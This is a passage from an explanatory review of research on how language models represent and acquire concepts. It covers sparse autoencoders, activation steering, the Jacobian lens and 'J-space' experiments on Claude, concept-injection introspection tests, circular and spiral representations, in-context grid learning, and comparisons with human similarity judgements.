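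In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored about as high on automatic measures of interpretability as features from trained models. Text already has a lot of structure, and even a random network preserves information about which word it received. The random networks' features tended to respond to particular tokens, whereas trained models had more abstract features. Still, the fact that a feature makes sense to a person does not show that the model learned it or uses it.

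Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders the same year. They tried to detect harmful requests, including kinds absent from the training examples. A simple classifier trained on the raw activations did better than classifiers that used the autoencoder's features, and the team decided to give sparse autoencoders lower priority. The test put the method at a slight disadvantage, because it is meant for finding features nobody has thought to look for and the team already knew what they wanted to detect. Still, the classifiers that used the autoencoder's features should have done well if one of those features had cleanly represented harmful intent.

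Liu and colleagues attribute these problems to the lack of an agreed criterion for when a feature captures a concept. Without one, researchers cannot say which of two dictionaries is right.

### Changing a concept inside the model

A better test of a direction is to change it and see how the output changes. In 2024 Anthropic fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest normal value, and Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Researchers can also remove a feature by subtracting it from the activation, then see what the model can no longer do.

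Such a large change may push the model into a state that no ordinary text produces. A direction that only makes a model say "bridge" more often might represent a tendency to produce the word rather than the concept of a bridge. Someone who has the concept of a spider can draw inferences from it, so changing "spider" to "ant" inside a model should also change the inferences the model draws.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ran this test with a method they call the Jacobian lens. They calculated how a tiny change to an activation in one layer would change the final layer's activations, for the same token and all later ones, and averaged the effect over 1,000 texts. Apart from a rescaling step, the lens then works like this:

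scores for all tokens = *W* × *J* × activation

Here *J* is the average effect and *W* contains the model's output weights. The lens gives each token in the vocabulary a direction that tends to make the model output that token, now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. The team then swapped the readings for "spider" and "ant" and left the rest of the activation unchanged, and Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, similar swaps produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

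The "spider" direction might already contain some "8", in which case the swap would have changed the answer without any inference. If so, swapping "spider" for "ant" should work at the same layers as swapping "8" for "6", but it took effect in layers about 17% earlier. Nanda finds this persuasive. However, when his team repeated the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, the two kinds of swap were about equally effective on some of the questions he checked.

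A second experiment tested whether one direction supports many inferences. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the direction for "France" with the one for "China" while the model answered questions about the country's capital, language and continent, and the answers changed to match China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. Either the model calculates with small numbers in some other way, or the direction for the word "seven" is not the one it uses for the quantity.

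### Features shared across languages

If a direction represents dogs rather than the word "dog", it should also be active for the Spanish word "perro". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced which features in Claude 3.5 Haiku led to particular outputs. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Willison, 2025) summarises one result, that the same prompt in three languages used similar circuits. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) reports that models form a shared space for all their languages in the middle layers, whether or not English dominated their training.

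Gurnee's team found causal evidence that Claude uses directions for English words when answering in Chinese. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", Claude answers with the Chinese word for "big", and the lens shows the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers along with the Chinese answer. When the team replaced the directions for those English words with the ones for "long" and "longer", Claude answered with the Chinese word for "long".

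The lens can only describe an activation with tokens from the vocabulary, so even a direction that belongs to no language would appear as the words closest to it. English words in the lens's output are therefore not enough to conclude that the model thinks in English. The swap does show that Claude uses something shared between English and Chinese when it produces a Chinese word.

### Circles, curves and context

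All these methods assume that one direction corresponds to one concept. For some concepts, that is too simple. In 2024 Joshua Engels and colleagues found that several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the days lay along a line from 1 to 7, Sunday would be far from Monday. On a circle, day *k* is at

(cos(360° × *k*/7), sin(360° × *k*/7))

so every day is the same distance from the next, and adding two days is a turn of about 103 degrees from any starting point. Neither of the two numbers means much without the other. When Engels's team moved activations around the circle, the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Saturday changed to match.

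Models represent numbers with a more elaborate shape. *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) describes work by Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark, who found that three mid-sized models place whole numbers on a kind of spiral that repeats every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The part that repeats every 10 puts 27 and 37 in the same position, which helps the models find the last digit of a sum. Interventions confirmed that the models use the spiral to add and subtract. *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) reports that one model arranges 38 objects in the night sky on a sphere, which is a surface rather than a curve.

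The shape affects how researchers should intervene. A straight line from Monday to Thursday cuts across the inside of the circle, where no day lies, while the curve passes through Tuesday and Wednesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that in Llama 3.1 8B, distances along the curve matched differences in the model's output better than straight-line distances did. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that when researchers moved activations gradually along such curves, the model's descriptions of colours and temperatures changed smoothly.

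*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) concludes that describing representations as purely linear is often inadequate, even when a simple classifier can read the concept. This seems right for days and numbers. A weaker version of the linear hypothesis, in which a concept occupies a small group of directions, remains viable because a circle fits in a plane, which needs only two. Most of the examples also have an obvious order or layout that researchers knew beforehand, as in the studies of grid-like codes in the brain, and nobody has shown what shape, if any, a concept such as "dog" has.

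The activation for "dog" also varies with the sentence it appears in. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how the activations of about 1,000 words shifted when the surrounding sentence changed. They compared a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept") with five others that drew attention to, for example, a thing's sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. Each new sentence shifted different concepts in different ways. The most important direction accounted for only 7% to 15% of the movement, whereas a single direction would account for most of it if every concept shifted in the same way.

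The movements followed a pattern, though. Abstract words moved in more varied directions than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Hu and colleagues used the pattern in one model to predict movements in another better than chance. They suggest that a concept's relation to other concepts stays stable while its position changes with context. The correlations are modest, at most about 0.4, and the sentences were artificial, but the study gives a good reason to treat any single "dog" vector as an average.

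### Concepts that Claude sometimes detects

Researchers can ask people what they are thinking about. A language model will also answer that question, but it could be imitating the human writing about thoughts that it learned from. Lindsey therefore checked Claude's answers against concepts he had added himself. He told Claude that he might inject a thought into its activations and asked whether it noticed one. In some trials, he added a concept's vector while Claude answered.

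He counted a trial as a success only if Claude said that it detected something before it mentioned the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Otherwise Claude could have inferred the answer from its own earlier words. In one failed trial, the injected concept was "ocean", and Claude denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was injected at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect an injected concept.

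The vectors did not make Claude say yes more often to unrelated yes-or-no questions, which is evidence against a general bias toward yes. Claude might also claim to detect the ocean because the vector makes it more likely to talk about the ocean. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt so that Claude would name a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18%.

Claude also detected random vectors, which represent no concept, in 9 of 100 trials when they were much stronger. Part of the ability may therefore be a general sensitivity to disturbance. That would explain how Claude notices that something is unusual, but not how it names the right concept. When Lindsey did not explain the set-up and only asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, its answers suggested detection in 2 of 50 trials.

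In another experiment, which did not ask Claude to introspect, Lindsey inserted the out-of-place word "bread" into one of its replies and then asked about it. Claude called the word an accident. When he also injected the vector for "bread" before that point, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. Lindsey stresses that these abilities are unreliable and may depend on narrow mechanisms. He did not directly test whether Claude represents having a thought, as opposed to the thought itself.

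### A workspace for concepts in use

Gurnee's team asked which of a model's representations are available for reports like these. They compared their results with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes at once and that people become conscious of information when it enters a workspace that many of those processes can access. They call the corresponding part of a model the J-space. It consists of the activations that can be formed by combining a few of the lens's directions, usually no more than 25.

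The team took vectors for concepts much as Lindsey did and split each into a part inside the J-space, which held 6% to 7% of the variance, and a part outside it. They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping the part inside the J-space for another item's put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the part outside. Claude can also hold a concept in the J-space when told to. When it was asked to concentrate on citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "orange".

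The most informative experiment used passages in Spanish. The lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task, and the team replaced it with "French". When asked which language the passage was in, Claude then answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The J-space contained information about the language during both kinds of task, but Claude used that information only to answer questions. It must also represent the language in some other form, which it uses for writing.

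The team found a similar division when they removed the ten strongest J-space directions at each token. When they did this across enough layers, Claude could almost never answer questions with a hidden middle step, but it judged the sentiment of a text and answered multiple-choice questions nearly as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems dropped less if it could write out its steps.

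Nanda finds the evidence for a kind of working memory compelling, and his team reproduced the main results on Qwen. He takes no firm position on the comparison with a global workspace. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory for the brain, see many parallels but asked for evidence of ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee's team then gave Claude blends of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, activations switched sharply to one country or the other.

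Patrick Butlin and colleagues remain doubtful, because nobody has found separate specialised modules in the model that a workspace would connect. The brain also sustains its workspace with signals that loop back to earlier areas, whereas a language model processes each token in one pass through its layers. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has subjective experience.

The lens finds only concepts whose name is a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It also lists concepts without the relations between them. If it lists "spider", "legs" and "eight", we can't tell whether the model has connected the number to the legs or to the spiders.

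## How a language model acquires a concept

Before training, a language model's weights are random numbers that encode no knowledge. Training adjusts the weights to reduce errors in next-token prediction. Researchers also describe a kind of learning that happens after training, called in-context learning. For example, if someone tells a chatbot that Strawberry is the name of a new phone, it will use the word that way for the rest of the conversation. This changes the model's activations but not its weights.

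### Why words used alike get similar vectors

We can treat the weights that a language model uses to score a possible next word as that word's vector. After each prediction, training changes the vector roughly like this:

change in a word's vector = learning rate × (*y* − *p*) × activation

Here *p* is the probability the model gave the word, and *y* is 1 if the word came next and 0 otherwise. So the vector of the word that came next moves towards the activation for the preceding text, and the vectors of all other words move away from it.

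Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, studied the effect with simple sentences about which organism has which property. A smaller, made-up set shows the same thing. A 1 means that the word can complete "The organism that … is the":

| | dog | cat | rose | tulip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| moves around | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| grows roots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
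| barks | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| purrs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| has thorns | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| grows from a bulb | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose the model starts by giving each word a probability of 0.25. "Dog" completes the first sentence half the time and "cat" the other half, so for both words the average value of (*y* − *p*) is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. For "rose" and "tulip" it is −0.25. The vectors for "dog" and "cat" therefore move in one direction and those for "rose" and "tulip" in the opposite direction. The sentence about barking then separates "dog" from "cat". None of the sentences includes the fact that dogs and cats are animals, but the vectors for the two words end up more alike because the words complete some of the same sentences.

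*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) uses WordNet, a database that links nouns to more general ones, such as "owl" to "bird" and "bird" to "animal". Words that are close together in WordNet also tend to occur near each other in real text. Nava and Wyart proved that, under simple conditions, this pattern is enough to produce vectors whose largest differences separate broad groups, such as plants and animals, and whose smaller differences separate narrower ones, such as birds and fish. They found this arrangement in static embeddings and in the output weights of Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. A hierarchy in a model's vectors is therefore not evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

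### From broad distinctions to fine ones

Rumelhart's network separated plants from animals before it separated birds from fish. In *Semantic Cognition* (2004), Timothy Rogers and James McClelland used this to explain why children's concepts seem to develop in the same order. They argued that a network first learns the distinctions that many properties jointly support. Andrew Saxe, McClelland and Surya Ganguli later worked out the mathematics for simplified networks in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018).

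The table above is enough to follow their argument. To measure how strongly it supports the contrast between animals and plants, give each animal a weight of ½ and each plant −½. For each row, add up the weights of the words marked 1. The totals are 1, −1, ½, ½, −½ and −½, and their squares add up to 3. The strength of the contrast is the square root of that, about 1.73. The same calculation for "dog" against "cat", with weights of 0.71 and −0.71, gives a strength of 1. In a network with two layers of weights, what the network has learned of a contrast grows at a rate proportional to

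*a* × (*s* − *a*)

where *s* is the strength of the contrast in the data and *a* is how much of it the network has learned so far. If both contrasts start at 0.01, the network has learned only about a sixth of the difference between dogs and cats when it has learned half of the difference between animals and plants. In a network with one layer, the rate is just *s* − *a*, and both contrasts reach the halfway point together.

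Researchers can look for this order in language models whose developers publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. The clearest result is in *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026), which describes a model trained on an artificial language. The language's words fell into two broad categories, each divided into two and then into two again. The model had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle ones by step 69,000 and the narrowest by step 134,000.

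Results from ordinary text are less clear. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) reports when a classifier could first detect each of 35 categories of word in Pythia-160M, a small open model. All 35 became detectable between steps 128 and 1,000 of a 143,000-step training run. That interval included only four checkpoints, and 19 of the categories became detectable at the same one, so any order among them would be hard to see.

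Other studies seem to show the opposite order. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), features from early checkpoints detected suffixes and irregular plurals, while those from later checkpoints responded to more abstract patterns. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025) found that a model's features first responded to particular tokens and only later to concepts. Features that captured correspondences between English and Japanese came last.

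The two sets of results may be compatible. Saxe's theory is about how a network groups items it can already tell apart. A language model receives a different vector for each token from the start, and even random networks have features that respond to particular tokens. Some early token features may therefore come from the input rather than from learning. But that doesn't explain the features for suffixes, and the evidence that language models learn broad categories of meaning first is still limited.

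### Teaching a model invented categories

When a model is trained on ordinary text, researchers can't easily tell whether it inferred a fact or read it somewhere. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by inventing eight things with meaningless names. They divided the eight into two groups of four, and each group into two pairs. Members of a group shared some invented properties, and members of a pair shared others. The team mixed sentences about these things into the ordinary training text of Pythia and OLMo 2 models, with the added sentences making up 2% to 4% of the tokens.

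In one example, the models were given a sentence saying that the bisder "chubbles bragely", but none saying this about the ruper, the other member of its pair. They still came to assign a higher probability to the ruper having this property than to it having comparable properties of things outside the pair. When the team left out the shared properties, this difference disappeared. Before OLMo 2 1B was given the new sentences, its activations showed no trace of the invented categories. Afterwards, a standard clustering method recovered the whole tree from the activations.

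Models that had read more ordinary text beforehand generalised better. Larger models generalised less well than smaller ones from the same number of sentences. Sobotka and colleagues found that larger models memorised the facts faster, and suggest that this gives them less need to use the categories. However, the largest model had only 7 billion parameters, and eight things in a simple hierarchy are much easier to memorise than a real vocabulary.

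### Words on an invented grid

All of this learning changed the models' weights. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), tested whether context alone can rearrange a model's concepts. They placed 16 familiar but unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid, then listed the words along a random path that moved one square at a time. They gave the list, without explanation, to Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. They counted its prediction of the next word as correct if the predicted word was adjacent to the current one on the grid.

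Accuracy rose slowly at first and then quickly. To find out whether the activations had changed too, the team averaged the recent activations for each word and calculated:

energy = Σ |average for one word − average for its neighbour|²

The sum runs over all pairs of neighbours on the grid. The energy fell as the list grew longer, and it reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. When the team plotted the averages along the two directions of greatest variation, the words formed a recognisable grid. In another test, which arranged the words on a ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their usual meanings would suggest, but by layer 26 they were on opposite sides, matching their positions on the ring.

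New context did not always replace what the model had already learned. When Park's team put the days of the week on a ring in a scrambled order, the two main directions in the model's representations still showed the normal week, and the next two showed the scrambled one. But with enough context, the model's predictions followed the scrambled order.

Park and colleagues conclude that a model can reorganise its concepts to fit the context. In 2026, Andy Arditi proposed a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*. Language models contain attention heads, components that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one. Some copy from the previous token. Others, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy the word that followed it. If "bird" came after "apple" once, the model can predict "bird"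 the next time it reads "apple". Consecutive words in the list are always neighbours on the grid, so this method gives correct answers without any knowledge of the grid.

Arditi reproduced the experiment and got an accuracy of about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words. When he switched off the 4 strongest induction heads of the model's 1,024 heads, accuracy fell to about 0.60. Switching off 32 other heads, chosen at random, only reduced it to about 0.85. When he switched off the 32 strongest induction heads, accuracy fell to about 0.40, but the grid in the activations remained. The grid is therefore not enough for good predictions.

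Copying could also produce the grid itself. The heads that copy from the previous token mix each word's activation with those of its neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and this step alone produced a grid. He admits that copying does not explain why the grid appears so late in the list, since these heads are active from the beginning.

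Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that the model both copies and infers the structure. They alternated between a grid and a ring made of the same 16 words, and found both arrangements in the activations at the same time, in separate sets of directions. When they inserted an activation from a grid list into a ring list, the model favoured neighbours on the grid, including pairs that had not occurred in the ring list. But the model had probably read those pairs in the grid list, so the inserted activation could have carried copied information. In one test, a version of Park's energy measure also rose slightly with more context, from 0.785 to 0.828, although a better match to the structure should have lowered it.

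A more serious limit is that models often fail to use the structure they learn from a prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) reproduced Park's result in four open models and then tested whether the models could use the grid. In one task, the models saw examples of a rule, such as moving two squares down, and had to apply it to another word. On the four-by-four grid, they were right only about 40% of the time. When the prompt gave each word's coordinates, some models scored above 75%. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, leading models of 2025, did better when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids.

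So the models barely use the information in the activation grid for anything except continuing the list. By the definition of representation given earlier, the grid is weak evidence of a new concept.

Context has more effect when a model already has suitable categories. Sobotka and colleagues trained models on the shared properties of their invented things, then used the prompt to give one of them a new property. After a few repetitions, the models extended the property to the other member of the pair. When the prompt implied a different grouping from the one in training, the models came to use the prompt's grouping.

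### How people and models differ as learners

| | A person | A model in training | A model in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language received | Under 100 million words by age 13 | Often trillions of tokens | Whatever fits in the prompt |
| Examples needed | Sometimes one | Usually many | Sometimes one |
| Outlasts the session | Often | Yes, until later training changes it | No |
| Overwrites old knowledge | Usually little | Sometimes a lot | No |

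The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on small amounts of text, estimated the figure for people. OLMo 2 1B, a small model by current standards, was trained on 4 trillion tokens, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026). If a token is about three-quarters of a word, that is at least 30,000 times as much language as a 13-year-old has received. The ratio exaggerates the difference in efficiency, because children also see and handle the things people talk about, and the model learns about far more subjects than any child.

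The number of examples needed is harder to compare. In 1978 Susan Carey and Elsa Bartlett found that many three- and four-year-olds learned part of the meaning of an unfamiliar colour word after hearing it once or twice. Sobotka's models were trained on each invented fact at least 5,000 times, though fewer repetitions might have been enough. The children already knew what colours were, while the models had to learn new categories as well as new words. A fair comparison would require teaching both the same invented categories and counting the examples. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, concludes that models are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks, but those tasks require much more than forming a concept.

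The evidence on overwriting is better. When Sobotka's team stopped including the invented facts in the training text, the models gradually lost the ability to generalise from them. In another experiment, the team sorted the same names into new categories, and the models forgot the old categories and learned the new ones less well than models that had never been trained on the old ones. This is the catastrophic interference that McCloskey and Cohen found, which is much milder in people. Developers reduce the problem by shuffling the training text, so that a model keeps training on text about robins while it learns about penguins.

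### In-context learning and the hippocampus

A model can use a fact after reading it once, without changing what it learned in training. This resembles fast learning in the hippocampus. Induction heads use one part of an earlier passage to retrieve what came with it. The girl's hippocampus did something similar with an earlier experience when her brother said "penguin". *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) explores this parallel between induction heads and people's memory for events.

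Park and colleagues point to another similarity between models and brains. In earlier experiments, volunteers saw pictures of objects in an order based on a hidden network, and fMRI scans showed traces of that network in the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex. Arditi's objection may apply here too, since each object could simply have reminded people of its neighbours.

Unlike changes to synapses in the hippocampus, which can last for years, what a model learns in context is lost when the conversation ends. Some chatbots save notes and add them to later prompts, but the model has to read them again each time. In this respect, context is more like working memory, which holds what someone is currently thinking about. H.M. could follow a conversation, although he soon forgot it. But working memory holds only a few items, while a model can retrieve exact words from thousands of tokens earlier.

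An ordinary language model also has nothing like consolidation, because nothing passes from its context into its weights. Developers can include old conversations in later training, but they decide which ones to use, and the result is usually a new version of the model.

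## Whether models organise concepts as people do

People and language models learn in very different ways, but they could still organise concepts alike. Researchers test this by comparing which things each treats as similar, because the individual numbers in a model's activations don't correspond to those in a person's judgements. If people and a model both treat dogs as similar to wolves and unlike cars, and also agree about thousands of other things, that is some evidence that they organise concepts alike.

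### How researchers compare two systems

The usual method is representational similarity analysis. Researchers choose a set of items, measure how far apart each system places every pair, and calculate how well the two lists of distances agree. With made-up distances for three items:

| Pair | Distance in system A | Rank in A | Distance in system B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and wolf | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
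| Dog and car | 4 | 2 | 35 | 2 |
| Wolf and car | 5 | 3 | 60 | 3 |

Researchers often compare only the ranks. When there are no ties, the formula is:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × Σ *d*² / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Here *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks, and *n* is the number of pairs. Every *d* is 0, so the correlation is 1, the highest possible. If B's last two distances were swapped, the correlation would be 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

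The two sets of distances have little in common apart from their order. In A, the dog lies on a straight line between the wolf and the car, because 1 + 4 = 5. Someone could give B's distances as ratings of how different the things are, but no three points in ordinary space have those distances, because 10 + 35 is less than 60. The ordinary correlation between the two sets is still 0.96, even though it takes account of the sizes of the distances.

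The method also does not show why two items are close. System A might place dogs near wolves because they look alike, and system B because the two words occur in similar sentences. Even a high correlation does not show that either system uses these distances for anything, and such use is one of the conditions for representation.

### How a confound can produce a high score

With only three pairs, two unrelated systems would rank them identically one time in six. Using more items makes such chance agreement unlikely but does not remove confounds. Suppose researchers test 15 reptiles and 15 tools, which make 435 pairs, and two systems both place any two reptiles, or any two tools, closer together than a reptile and a tool. Even if the systems' arrangements within each group are unrelated, their overall rank correlation would be about 0.75. Researchers can detect this by repeating the calculation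 for reptiles alone and for tools alone, where the correlation would be about zero.

A model can group things much as people do without using their meaning. If every animal in a set of photographs stood on grass and every vehicle on tarmac, a system that detected only the colour of the ground would still separate the animals from the vehicles.

Researchers usually measure how similar two activations are by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, note that a model's activations lie within a narrow cone, so the cosine may mostly reflect what all of them share. For example, the activations (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98, but subtracting their average, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which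 have a cosine of −1. Schiekiera's team therefore subtracted the average activation over all their words before comparing any two.

### Choosing the odd one out

One of the largest sets of human similarity judgements uses THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects. More than 12,000 people looked at photographs of three objects at a time and picked the one least like the other two, producing 4.7 million usable choices. The third object affects which shared properties of the other two matter. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), a tomato and milk go together as food if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

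In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) had two models make the same 4.7 million choices. GPT-3.5 could not process images, so it received the objects' names and short descriptions. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received photographs.

The team then looked for a small set of dimensions that would explain the choices. Each object gets a score of zero or more on each dimension, and the similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. Invented scores for the tomato example show how this works:

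| | Food and drink | Drink | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Milk | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wine | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Table | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Among tomato, milk and table, the table is the odd one out, because tomato and milk have a similarity of 1 and each has a similarity of 0 with the table. If wine replaces the table, the tomato becomes the odd one out, because milk and wine have a similarity of 2 and each has a similarity of only 1 with the tomato. The real procedure works backwards, starting with the choices and searching for scores that predict them while keeping most scores close to zero.

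| | GPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| New choices predicted from the dimensions (chance is 33%) | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Noise ceiling for those predictions | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Objects placed in the right one of 18 categories | 83.4% | 78.3% | 87.1% |
| Dimensions that were easy to interpret, out of 66 | 60 | 57 | 62 |
| Dimensions that correlated above 0.4 with a human one | 31 | 42 | – |

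The noise ceiling is the highest score any method could reach, given that neither people nor models always repeat their choice when they see the same three objects again. Each column gives results for predicting that system's own choices, so the first row shows how predictable each system is, not how closely it resembles people.

The last row bears most directly on whether models organise concepts as people do. Many of the models' dimensions, such as those for animals, food and vehicles, had human counterparts, although nobody had specified which properties to consider. The same procedure produced no interpretable dimensions from random vectors, so the procedure alone does not explain the models' dimensions.

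But a correlation of 0.4 is a lenient standard, because one dimension then accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other. The team kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the number already found for people, so the equal totals are not a finding. Among the unmatched dimensions, people had several for colours and shapes, while the models had more for narrow categories such as livestock and headwear. This is probably partly because GPT-3.5 never saw the photographs.

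### Concepts inferred from definitions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined activations instead of choices. They gave models a few completed examples about other things, then a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", followed by an arrow, and the model had to supply the word. They recorded the activation at the arrow, before the model had produced the word, so the activation can't simply reflect how the word is spelled.

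Most of their results come from Llama 3 70B, an open model trained only to predict the next token. It gave the right word for 79.5% of the descriptions after one example and 89.5% after 24. To test whether it was just copying, the team added the test description to the examples, with a wrong word or a random string as its answer. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong answer. As the team added correct examples about other things, the model increasingly gave the right word.

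The arrangement of the concepts also became stable. The team used representational similarity analysis to compare the activations after different numbers of examples with those after 120. The correlation was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24.

They then tested how well the activations predicted human judgements, with FastText, a set of static embeddings, for comparison:

| | Llama 3 70B | FastText |
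|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's similarity ratings for 999 pairs of words | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| People's odd-one-out choices predicted (chance is 33%, noise ceiling 68%) | 52.4% | 43.5% |
| Concepts placed in the right one of 23 categories | 90.6% | 77.9% |

On the odd-one-out choices, Llama scored a little over halfway between chance and the noise ceiling, and it did worst when people had relied on colour or texture. To assign concepts to categories, the team compared each concept with the average of each category's members, as in a prototype account. Comparing it with individual members, as in an exemplar account, worked about equally well, so the result does not favour either account.

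The activations also contained more specific knowledge, such as the relative sizes of animals. The team subtracted the activation for an ant from the one for a whale to get a direction for size, then measured where other animals fell along it. They did this for 52 combinations of a category and a property, and the typical correlation between these positions and people's ratings was 0.82.

This is probably the best evidence that text alone can produce an arrangement of concepts much like the human one. It is weaker evidence about how models use that arrangement. Among 67 open models, those whose arrangement was closer to Llama's did better on tests of language and reasoning, but they also tended to be larger, and size could explain their better results. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models may not use these representations when they write ordinary text. In the task, models also produce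 a word from its definition, so the results do not show whether a model that can name a concept would apply it correctly to new cases.

### Good and bad examples of a category

People treat some members of a category as better examples than others, but a model could get the categories right without making this distinction. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make it, using more than 40 models with up to 72 billion parameters. They used data from three classic experiments, two of them by Eleanor Rosch, in which people had rated how typical 1,049 items were of 34 categories. People rated an orange as a very typical fruit, for example, and a squash as a less typical one.

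The team first used k-means, a standard clustering procedure, to sort each model's vectors into groups without using the human categories. They then measured how well the groups matched those categories, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. Models averaged about 0.45 with static embeddings and 0.55 at their best layer. Size mattered little. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, and the older Word2Vec did about as well as many recent models. In OLMo-7B, agreement rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps, and only slowly after that.

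To test typicality, the team measured how close each item's vector was to the vector for its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's typicality ratings. The correlations were weak. BERT reached 0.38, but most models of the kind used in chatbots were below 0.15. The layers that separated categories best tended to match people's ratings less well than the static embeddings did.

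Shani and colleagues conclude that models capture the boundaries of human categories but miss much of their internal structure, such as how typical each member is. That seems right for the vectors they examined. But two words can have similar vectors for reasons unrelated to typicality, and a model may work out that a robin is a typical bird only when a question requires it. People had been asked to rate typicality, but the models were not. The study therefore compared people's considered answers with a much earlier stage of the models' processing.

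### Whether models compress more than people

Shani's team also compared how efficiently people and models group things. A good set of categories should be simple, but its members should also be alike. The team combined the two requirements into one score, where lower is better:

score = bits + spread

bits = log₂ *N* − (1/*N*) × Σ *n* log₂ *n*

Here *N* is the number of items and *n* is the number in each group. The bits measure how much knowing an item's group narrows down which item it is, so fewer, larger groups need fewer bits. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's vector and the centre of its group.

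The groups that k-means found in the models' vectors always scored better on this measure than the human categories did. Shani and colleagues infer that models favour statistical compression, while people keep less compact categories that serve other purposes, such as generalising flexibly and reasoning about causes.

A small example casts doubt on this inference. Suppose each of a model's vectors had only one number, with the robin at 1, the bat at 2, the penguin at 9 and the seal at 10.

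| Groups | Bits | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (robin, penguin) and mammals (bat, seal) | 1 | 16 | 17 |
| Robin with bat, penguin with seal | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |

The second grouping has a far better score because k-means groups these same vectors to minimise the spread within each group. People drew up their categories without seeing the vectors, so their categories were likely to score worse. The result shows that human categories are not the most compact way to divide a model's vectors, but not that the model uses the more compact groups k-means found. The team also found no correlation between a model's score and its performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

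### The same concepts in different tasks

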